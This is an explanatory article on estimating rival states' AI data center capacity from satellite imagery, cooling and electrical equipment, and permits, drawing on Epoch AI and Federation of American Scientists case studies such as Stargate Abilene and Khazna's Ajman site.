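# Monitoring rival AI data centers by satellite and energy footprint

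## What is being watched, and with what means

Remote monitoring of AI data centers tries to determine how much AI computing capacity a country has, and where it is, from outside the country and without its help. It relies mostly on satellite images and signs of heavy electricity use, such as substations, gas turbines, exhaust and waste heat. A state may use it to measure a rival's capacity, to check whether another state is keeping a promise, or to support a threat, as in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

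### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of specialized chips for training AI models (making them) or for inference (running the finished ones). Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts several buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart).

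Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia; Google and Amazon also design their own. Builders pack the chips tightly because those working on the same model have to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that takes up about half a square meter of floor. It holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Most of the other equipment on the site serves the racks. A substation lowers the grid's voltage, rows of diesel generators supply backup power, and some campuses have their own gas turbines.

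Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the room. The heat then escapes outdoors through cooling towers, which evaporate water, or through air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators with fans. This equipment needs open air, so it stands on the roof or beside the building, where it is visible from above.

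Electricity use, heat and computing capacity rise together. More chips need more power, the power becomes an equal amount of heat, and removing the heat takes more cooling towers or chillers. An observer who can measure any one of these can estimate the others, with some error at each step.

### Units of power and computing

IT power is the electricity used by the chips, the servers that hold them and the switches that connect the servers. Total facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other overheads. Both are measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt can power around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Unless a source states otherwise, power figures for a site give its capacity, the most it can draw. Consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because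 some equipment is idle or under maintenance.

Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Engineers more often quote ordinary PUE, which compares energy use over a period such as a year and is usually slightly lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets peak PUE at 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and at 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. A site with 100 MW of total facility power has 83 MW for computing at a peak PUE of 1.2, and 71 MW at 1.4.

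The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. As far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs use an 8-bit format.

Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, makes a convenient example. For the total facility power of one building there, Epoch AI collected six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The steps from there are short:

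- 147 MW of total facility power ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power.
- Epoch AI credits the site with about 130,000 H100e in late September 2025, when its IT power was that of one building.
- 105 MW ÷ 130,000 = about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power for each H100e.

Much of a data center's power does not go to its GPUs. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone, all the IT equipment uses 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility uses 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that the facility uses 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so about 60 of the Abilene building's 147 MW run the GPUs.

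News reports often give higher figures than these. A company that announces a "gigawatt campus" may mean total facility power, and may also mean the power it hopes to have when the last building opens.

### How large the sites are now

The five largest known sites are all in the United States. The first four columns below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last is power divided by computing capacity.

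| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (xAI in older sources) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

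For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, is the exception, with more power than Abilene but less computing capacity. Amazon fits its sites with its own Trainium chips, which on these estimates deliver less computing per watt than the hardware elsewhere. Power is therefore a good guide to computing capacity only if the observer also knows whose chips a site uses.

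The order at the top deserves little weight. As recently as November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Epoch AI also expects an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80 percent of the time, and the gap between first and second place is a factor of 1.2. (Colossus 2 is one of the better-documented sites, so its own figure is probably firmer than that.)

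The database covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, or 1.3 times the IT power. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the database held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its researchers looked for the largest sites first and concentrated on the United States, so the missing capacity is probably in many smaller sites and perhaps a large one abroad.

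In September 2026, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the largest IT power at any one operating site rose from 237 MW in August 2024, at a Google campus in Nebraska, to 946 MW in June 2026, at Colossus 2. The record doubles about every ten months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 8 to 13 months, which is equivalent to growing 2.3-fold each year.

The trend rests on six record-setting dates, and on two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. The size and date of each record are uncertain. When Campos and Cottier randomly shifted the points within their margins of error 10,000 times, yearly growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times. Three sites due in 2028 would also have about half the power that the trend predicts. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW. Campos and Cottier treat this as weak evidence of a slowdown, which seems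 right because it depends on a few construction schedules that may slip or speed up. The ten-month doubling time fits the past two years fairly well but is an unreliable guide to the next two.

Computing capacity has grown faster still. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year. Dividing this by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power gives about 1.4, which is consistent with the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. An outside observer who measured a new site's power perfectly but assumed last year's chips would therefore underestimate its computing capacity by about 30 percent.

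### Satellites and what they can resolve

States use the term "national technical means" for their own systems for monitoring one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes these as systems that operate outside the other country's territory, including photoreconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance. States run them even when they have no treaty to verify, because the systems also supply basic intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, the term comes from a 1972 missile treaty, whose negotiators deliberately left it vague.

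Governments own intelligence satellites, choose their targets, and keep the images and their quality secret. Their analysts can compare the images with intercepted communications and other secret sources. Companies such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor own commercial satellites, and their customers can publish the images they buy so that others can check them. Nearly everything in the open literature on data centers comes from commercial or free public images. A government with intelligence satellites can also buy commercial images, so it can see at least what they show.

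What a satellite image can show depends first on its resolution, the length on the ground that one side of a pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters. At that resolution the Abilene campus, which covers about 3.5 square kilometers, fills 35,000 pixels, enough to show cleared land and new roofs but not cooling equipment. The cooling tower fans at a Google data center in Omaha are 5.5 meters across, about half a Sentinel-2 pixel. The same fan is 11 pixels wide in a 50-centimeter commercial image and 18 in a 30-centimeter image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 50 centimeters as the coarsest resolution at which an analyst can identify the main features of a site. The small fans on air-cooled chillers generally require a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

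Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At those rates, a picture of the whole Abilene campus costs roughly $50 to $1,000 or more. That is a trivial expense for one known site, but not for a search of an entire country.

Revisit time is how long a satellite or group of satellites takes to return to the same place. ESA's *SENTINEL-2 MISSION GUIDE* gives a revisit time for two Sentinel-2 satellites of five days at the equator and two to three days at middle latitudes, under cloud-free conditions. If cloud hides a site on half of all passes, independently each time, a five-day revisit yields one usable picture every ten days on average, and a rainy season can produce a much longer gap. Such gaps do little harm when tracking construction, which takes a year or more, but they are far more serious for an observer who wants to know whether a finished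 site was running last week. High-resolution commercial satellites photograph small areas, often to order, and old pictures are easier to get than new ones. Radar satellites, which send out microwaves and record the echo, work through cloud and at night, but an echo is harder to read than a photograph.

Apart from the radar images, all the pictures described so far are optical. They record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and show what a site looks like. Thermal images record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so they also work at night. They can show that a cooling tower is warmer than its surroundings, a sign that the machines indoors are on. Cloud blocks both optical and thermal images.

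The greater weakness of thermal satellite images is their low resolution. Thermal infrared has a wavelength about twenty times that of visible light, and the smallest detail a mirror of a given size can resolve grows in proportion to the wavelength, so a thermal camera in orbit produces a much coarser picture than an optical camera with the same mirror. Sentinel-2 doesn't help, because its bands stop at shortwave infrared, well short of the wavelengths at which a warm roof glows. Epoch AI uses thermal cameras on drones at some sites, but a state watching a rival can't count on permission to fly them.

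### The four questions

An observer has to establish, in order, where a site is, how large it is, whether it is running, and what it is for. The order matters because the observer has to find a campus before counting its chillers, and needs some idea of what full load would look like before judging whether the site is busy.

Analysts judge a data center's location and size mainly from what stands outdoors. Optical satellite images show this well, although the Federation of American Scientists warns that they are better for tracking a known site than for finding an unknown one. Analysts use energy monitoring to tell whether a site is running, inferring activity from electricity supply, fuel use, emissions or heat. Purpose is the hardest to establish from outside, because a hall looks the same from above whether it is training a new model, serving customers, or doing both at once for several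 companies, and its use can change from one month to the next.

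## Finding a data center and following its construction

Most searches start from written sources. Epoch AI finds leads in company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and looks at satellite images once it has at least a rough location. Its search of Madison County, Mississippi, followed the usual order.

### From a lead to an exact location

1. Get a lead. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and its researchers then read that some were in Madison County.
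2. Search the area in free images. On Google Earth, a large patch of freshly cleared land stood out in the county. Sentinel-2 pictures serve the same purpose and are more up to date.
3. Zoom in and compare. The patch held buildings that could have been data centers, and they matched an Amazon data center that Epoch AI had already identified in Indiana.
4. Buy a high-resolution image, either from a supplier's archive or by ordering a new one. This is the picture that shows cooling units and generators, and it makes sense only after the free images have narrowed a county down to a few square kilometers.
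5. Check the site against permits and company records, which may name the owner and give the planned number of buildings.

If the free images turn up nothing, Epoch AI's researchers return to written sources, using AI tools to search permit databases and other records. They often find a more precise address this way. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

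Permit applications are very useful for tracking data centers in the United States. A data center there normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some applications also include blueprints. A government monitoring a rival country can't count on finding such records, since even American local governments differ in what they publish.

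Company records are incomplete too. VNET, a Chinese data center landlord with shares listed in the United States, announced its agreement with the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia just as land clearing began there, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The campus's likely tenant, ByteDance, is private. Several of China's largest data center landlords have never listed either, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

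Satellite images could have shown land being cleared at Madison nearly four months before Amazon announced its plans, but with little certainty that the site would be a data center. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the first clearing to October 2, 2023, and Site Selection's *Amazon Delivers Record Package to Mississippi* dates the announcement to late January 2024. The land was a state "mega-site" of more than 1,000 acres, and the first months of building a car factory there would have looked much the same from orbit.

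### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A large, pale building with a flat roof could be a data hall, a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top that appear as dark holes in some images. Most large AI data centers have them, but Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. New Carlisle, the second-largest known site, cools its chips directly with outside air, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in the same space. For now, the surest way to recognize an Amazon building is to compare it with a known one, as in the Madison search. An observer needs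 a known example for each builder, and most public examples are American.

Backup generators are thinner boxes without fans that sit in evenly spaced rows along the sides of the hall. At its Prometheus site, Meta houses some of the computers in weatherproof tents, which have prefabricated power and cooling modules but no diesel backup generators, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026).

Substations vary the most between countries. In the United States, a substation is usually an open gray lot with transformers, thin steel frames and cables. In China, the same equipment often sits inside a rectangular building, and the cables coming out of it are the main clue. The Federation of American Scientists reports indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as well, probably to protect the equipment from the heat. An analyst used to outdoor substations could easily mistake an indoor one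 for a storage shed. An analyst could also wrongly assume that a substation next to a data hall powers it, when the substation may serve a neighboring factory.

### From bare ground to a running hall

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding (the outer walls), installation of cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when engineers test the equipment and bring it into use. Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show most of the work between clearing and roofing. Sharper images of the foundations are worth buying because the foundations can show where the rows of racks will go, and the roof soon covers them.

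Builders don't always follow this order. In a February 2025 image of the Ulanqab campus, five buildings had chillers but none had a complete roof. An analyst who expected the cooling equipment to come last would have underestimated the project's progress.

Commissioning happens mostly indoors, so analysts have to infer it. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Epoch postpones the date if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.

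Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes an image from September 26, 2025, in which Building 1 had all its equipment and many cars were parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction machinery still stood around Building 2. Four days later the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI counted Building 1 as running from the date of the image and Building 2 only from late December.

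A building can also look finished well before it runs. Abilene's Buildings 3 and 4 seemed complete on March 24, 2026, but on April 22 Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which accounts for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI put the start of Buildings 3 and 4 in late May.

Many of the start dates in the database therefore come from a rule of thumb, and an error of a month or two in either direction wouldn't be surprising. Forecasts are weaker still. In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. For four of them, its later IT power estimates allow a check, using a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others:

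| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached, on later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not yet in early December 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All four ran late. Some of the apparent delay may come from revised estimates of what each building holds. But construction delays are common, and a forecaster who extrapolates from a site's recent progress will tend to predict completion too early. For a state worried about a rival, predicting too early is safer than predicting too late, though it makes the rival look months further ahead than it is.

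### Khazna's announcements at Ajman

Analysts can also use satellite images to check a builder's claims about itself. The best-documented case is a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the UAE, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. It is being built by Khazna, the largest data center provider in the Middle East and North Africa. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with free images from May 2024 to November 2025.

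| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards with vehicles and storage units |
| October 14–15, 2024 | Ground broken; complete in 15 months; operational by the third quarter of 2025 | An outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, which proved to be the start of a road |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete; initial phase due in December 2026 (April 21) | Foundations unfinished, with bare ground to the east (April 3) |
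| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | Steel frame nearing completion, with some foundation in the east still exposed |
| November 13, 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

Khazna had broken ground, as it claimed, but its opening date was not realistic, and the announcement itself gives some reason to doubt it. In G42's *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* (2024), Khazna promised to complete the building in 15 months and have it operating by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, so the dates agree only if Khazna was counting from about mid-2024 or meant to open before finishing the work. At the end of the third quarter of 2025, the building was still some way from having its cooling equipment.

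The images count heavily against Khazna's steel claim if it refers to the whole building. The April 3 image was taken 18 days before the press release, and a crew could have made a lot of progress in that time, but the frame was still incomplete in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company may, for instance, have meant only the steel for the initial phase, which Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* puts at 30 MW. The images are weaker evidence against that narrower claim.

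By April 2025 Khazna itself had dropped the early date. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* gives the new date as December 2026, 26 months after the original announcement. Later sources are roughly consistent with that. S&P Global (2025) expected the site to open in the second half of 2026, and Blackridge Research listed it as still under construction on April 30, 2026.

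The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the industry norm from concept to commissioning. That norm alone was reason to doubt the 2025 opening date, without any satellite images. The images gave specific dates to support that doubt. They also contradicted the claim about steel, which the norm could not have done. However, Khazna had already made the site's location public.

### How much warning construction gives

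Warning time here means the interval between the first visible work on a site and the first operation of AI chips there. The table uses Epoch AI's dates, including those in its *Colossus 2* and *Colossus 1*. The last column gives each site's IT power when it began operating.

| Site | First work | First operation | Warning (days) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Madison, Mississippi | October 2, 2023 | June 23, 2025 | 630 | 284 |
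| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 500 | 398 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 483 | 103 |
| VNET Ulanqab, China | March 25, 2024 | July 1, 2025 | 463 | 38 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 233 | 239 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 24, 2024 | August 11, 2024 | 109 | 35 |

At the four sites on open land, construction was visible 15 to 21 months before operation, but an observer with no lead would have had much less warning, because bare earth and foundations don't identify a data center. The first dated image showing generators at Madison is from March 11, 2025, 104 days before operation. The first dated images showing chillers in place were taken 146 days before operation at Ulanqab, 90 at Abilene and 41 at Colossus 2. The equipment probably arrived somewhat before each image, so the true intervals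 are longer. An observer who waited for recognizable equipment would have had about six weeks to five months of warning. A news report or permit that identifies the site at the clearing stage can add a year or more.

Chinese sites may give less warning. Everlyn and colleagues write that China routinely delivers 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, helped by plentiful power and labor and a lack of public protest. The Ulanqab campus only partly supports this. Epoch AI estimates that its five eastern buildings each took roughly a year from clearing to operation, but the campus took 586 days from the first clearing to pass 100 MW, and four buildings to the west are on course to take about two years each. The measured build time depends heavily on which event counts as the start. A cautious planner would assume a year for a new 100 MW facility in China and allow for the possibility of nine months.

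Reusing a building saves the most construction time. For Colossus 1, xAI took over a disused appliance factory in Memphis, and by September 2, 2024, 131 days after work began, the site had 100,000 H100e and 139 MW of IT power. (Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives 122 days for installing the 100,000 GPUs, presumably counting from a slightly later start.) Colossus 2 also began in an existing building, but its gas turbines were across the state line in Mississippi, so an observer watching only the building would have missed them.

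Refitting a working data center leaves even less to see. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a 169 MW AI data center in China's Hebei province. In the copy of Epoch AI's dataset that Globaia published in September 2026, the first sign of the upgrade is new chillers installed on existing buildings in July 2024. The upgrade involved no land clearing, so a search for bare earth would have missed it.

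Modular construction, in which factories make large sections that crews assemble on site, also saves time. Everlyn and colleagues call it the standard method in China, where Tencent was already using its third modular design in 2014. It doesn't guarantee speed, however, since Khazna also chose a modular design for Ajman.

Tents are the fastest data center structures to build. The satellite monitoring company SynMax reviewed 138 American data center projects, and the fastest was a Meta tent site where the first structures appeared 56 days after clearing began. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta began clearing land for a northern group of tents at the Prometheus site around June 2025, and that five of them had complete roofs by January 18, 2026. But the tents then had to wait for a gas power plant, which Epoch AI expected to be fully operational around the end of November 2026.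 That is about 18 months after clearing began, no faster than an ordinary building. When the buildings go up quickly, an observer should use the power supply to estimate when the site will start running, and a gas plant is at least as easy to see as a tent.

A data center can expand quickly once its first chips are running. Colossus 2 went from 239 MW to 946 MW of IT power in the eight months after it opened. An observer who has found a site should therefore keep buying satellite images of it after it opens.

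### How complete the public record is

Epoch AI has the most complete public database of AI data centers. When it launched in November 2025, it covered only 13 American sites, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46 percent of world capacity.

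To get this figure, Epoch AI compares the computing capacity at the sites it knows with a world total from its database of chip sales. This method has the great advantage of revealing capacity that Epoch AI hasn't found, though it doesn't show where that capacity is. The 90 percent confidence interval is very wide, from 30 to 79 percent. At the bottom of the range, more than two-thirds of the world's capacity is unaccounted for, and at the top only about a fifth is.

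The figure is also a share of computing capacity, not of sites or countries. Epoch AI has concentrated on the United States, so its coverage is probably well above 46 percent there and well below that elsewhere. It applies a lower size threshold abroad to correct for this, but permits and local news are harder to find there. Commercial databases may do better. Everlyn and colleagues describe one with more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, although it isn't limited to AI data centers.

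Some of the gaps come from Epoch AI's own rules. With a few exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it includes a planned site only once construction has started. Other gaps come from the method, which tends to miss sites that no news story or database mentions. Buildings without visible cooling equipment are also hard to confirm. These gaps exist even without deliberate concealment, which would make the task harder.

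Above all, it tends to miss sites under 100 MW. These are small only by current standards. At about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e, a site with 100 MW of IT power holds nearly 120,000 H100e, more than the leading data centers had in mid-2024. Some clusters are far smaller and share a building with other tenants, such as xAI's cluster in Atlanta, which has about 12,400 chips and 17 MW of IT power. Epoch AI takes the number of chips from a Business Insider report on documents submitted to a local development authority. It can't determine the number from the building's cooling equipment, which also serves other tenants.

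## Estimating power capacity from cooling and electrical equipment

Cooling equipment is usually the best outdoor evidence of how much power a data center can use. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site that can remove only 100 MW of heat can't run 150 MW of computers for long. Cooling capacity therefore shows the most power the site can sustain, which may be far more than it is using. Electrical equipment gives a second estimate, because all the site's power has to come through its substations or from its own turbines.

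### What the cooling equipment looks like from above

Most large AI data centers use air-cooled chillers, evaporative cooling towers or air-cooled condensers.

An air-cooled chiller transfers heat from the building's water to a refrigerant, and its fans blow outside air over a coil to carry the heat away. From above, it looks like a long box with a grid of small fans on top. The chillers at Stargate Abilene have 24 fans each and stand in rows beside the buildings.

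An evaporative cooling tower cools warm water by letting some of it evaporate. It has fewer but much larger fans than a chiller. The Federation of American Scientists describes towers as rectangular or square clusters with large circular openings. Many sites with towers also have water-cooled chillers, usually indoors. An observer who can see the towers doesn't need to see these chillers, because the heat they collect leaves through the towers.

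Like a cooling tower, an air-cooled condenser has large fans, but it is a form of dry cooling and evaporates no water. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes the sealed water loop at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. The water carries heat to large metal fins along the outside of the building, and 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, blow air over the fins. In a satellite image, these fans are easy to confuse with those of a cooling tower.

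Confusing cooling towers with dry coolers can make a capacity estimate badly wrong. Evaporating water absorbs a lot of heat, so a tower fan removes several times as much heat as a dry-cooling fan of the same size. Analysts may be unable to tell the two types apart even in an image sharp enough to measure every fan.

Local climate and water supply can help indicate which type of cooling a site uses. Evaporative systems work best in dry, cool climates and dry coolers suit places short of water, according to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*, though some sites combine the two. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and American public water systems, reports that many communities can't supply enough water on the hottest days of the year. Operators there may have to use dry cooling, which is less efficient and adds to electricity demand at the summer peak. The type of cooling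 therefore affects both how much heat each fan removes and how much power the site needs beyond its IT power, and an estimate has to account for both.

### From fans to megawatts

To turn pictures into power figures, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then fitted statistical models that predict a unit's cooling capacity from features visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. The rest of the calculation takes two formulas:

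- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting, so it is larger than 1. It is smaller than peak PUE because some of the site's electricity runs the cooling equipment and never becomes heat inside the building.

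Suppose an image shows 50 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.15. The IT power is 100 ÷ 1.15 = 87 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the total facility power is 122 MW.

Epoch AI tested the first part of this method, the capacity of the cooling units, at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A permit document gives the amount of water that the towers at one building can handle, so the two figures come from different evidence:

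1. The satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across.
2. From these features, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.
3. The permit document gives a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute.
4. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute equals one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat.
5. 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

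The results differ by less than 1 percent, but this is partly luck. The permit figure is converted from a water flow and holds only if the water cools by about 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius) as it passes through the tower. If the water cooled by 12 degrees Fahrenheit, the same flow would carry away 254 MW.

Converting cooling capacity to IT power poses a more serious difficulty. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, towers that remove 210.5 MW could serve 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the three buildings there at only 79 MW. An analyst with only the satellite image and the formula would have put the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure. Google may have installed spare towers, or allowed for hardware that the building doesn't yet hold.

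### Checking the result against the electrical equipment

Epoch AI compares its cooling estimates with whatever other evidence it can find. Its figure of 147 MW for one building at Abilene is based on six estimates, some of which were direct reports of power capacity, while others came from its cooling and chip models.

The highest of the six estimates, 190 MW, is 1.37 times the lowest, even though this is one of the best-documented sites in the world. Choosing one value was reasonable because averaging all six would have given too much weight to weak sources, but the choice depends on judgment, and another analyst could defend 155 MW.

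Other published figures for Abilene, most of them for the whole campus, allow a similar comparison. The campus has eight buildings.

| Evidence | Calculation | Total facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Two substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| Planned gas turbines | 1,180 MW ÷ 8 | 148 MW |
| Chip count | 50,000 chips × 1.91 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 | 152 MW |
| IT power that Crusoe, the developer, reported | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |

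The substation row uses the capacities in Epoch AI's record of the site. Substations are a good check on the power capacity of a finished campus but a poor one when the campus is half built. In September 2025 only the 200 MW substation was complete. Epoch AI judged it large enough for the first two buildings, but also estimated that those buildings need nearly 290 MW at full load. Either gas turbines would have had to supply the rest or the buildings would have had to run below capacity.

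The turbine total comes from Cleanview, which tracks power projects, and consists mostly of orders. It includes up to 29 GE Vernova turbines totaling about 1,000 MW, plus 180 MW from a second manufacturer. The September 2025 image showed five turbines in place and five under construction. At about 35 MW each, those ten would supply less than a third of the campus, so an observer who assumed they were the site's only power source would have badly underestimated its capacity. The turbines are due to become backup once the grid connection is live, and adding their capacity to the substations' would then count the same demand twice.

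To estimate power from the chip count, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power needed per chip, then by 1.14 to cover the rest of the IT equipment. It assumed 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in the first building. The figure of 1.91 kilowatts per chip comes from Colossus 2, whose owner has disclosed that 110,000 GB200s use about 210 MW.

Epoch AI trusts chip counts more than cooling equipment, but chip counts are harder to get, and a rival state has little reason to publish them. They are also easy to misread, because Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, while companies that announce "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. A reader who takes the announcement literally will estimate twice the actual power.

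In countries that publish permits for backup generators, analysts can use them as another check on capacity. An application for 50 generators of 3 MW each suggests a building that needs up to 150 MW. Builders often install enough generators to power the whole site, but some install far fewer, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. A low generator total is therefore weak evidence that a site is small.

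The close agreement in the table is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate. Crusoe presumably planned the substations and turbines around the same target of about 1.2 GW, so their capacities are not independent measurements of what the buildings use. The last two rows both assume a peak PUE of 1.4, and if the true value were 1.25, both would fall by 11 percent.

Later evidence nevertheless supports the estimate. On September 10, 2026, Oracle announced it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, close to the 105 MW of IT power implied by 147 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. It also matches the figure Crusoe had already reported, so it is stronger evidence for Crusoe's figure than for the cooling model.

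Oracle's total also casts doubt on one inference from the images. In a note on the chips installed in 2026, Epoch AI took their slightly larger chillers as a sign that each server used more power. But if the first two buildings have 103 MW each, Oracle's total implies that the next four also average 103 MW. The larger chillers may provide more spare cooling instead. In late October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected IT power of the campus from 843 to 824 MW.

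### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI usually gives its IT power estimates a margin of a factor of 1.4, which covers the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one estimate in twenty is off by more than a factor of 1.67.

A state can estimate a rival's total capacity with a smaller percentage error than the capacity of a single site, because independent errors partly cancel. On the same assumption, the estimated total for ten sites of equal size would fall within roughly 12 percent of the truth four times out of five. But shared errors don't cancel. If one company uses the same unfamiliar cooler at all ten sites, all ten estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

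The cooling model alone can have larger errors. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity may be as much as twice or as little as half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Fan speed is one likely reason, because a faster fan removes more heat by moving more air, and a satellite image doesn't show the fan's design speed.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference, such as an IT power estimate from a chip count, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. But the largest error was larger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model usually does worse on new cases than on those used to tune it. Errors are probably larger in countries where builders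 use unfamiliar equipment and no permits are available to correct a mistake.

This method's clearest failure so far was at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the large fans there for parts of evaporative cooling towers, and the model's estimate for one building was 1.5 GW. Its researchers recognized this was unrealistic for the building's size and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

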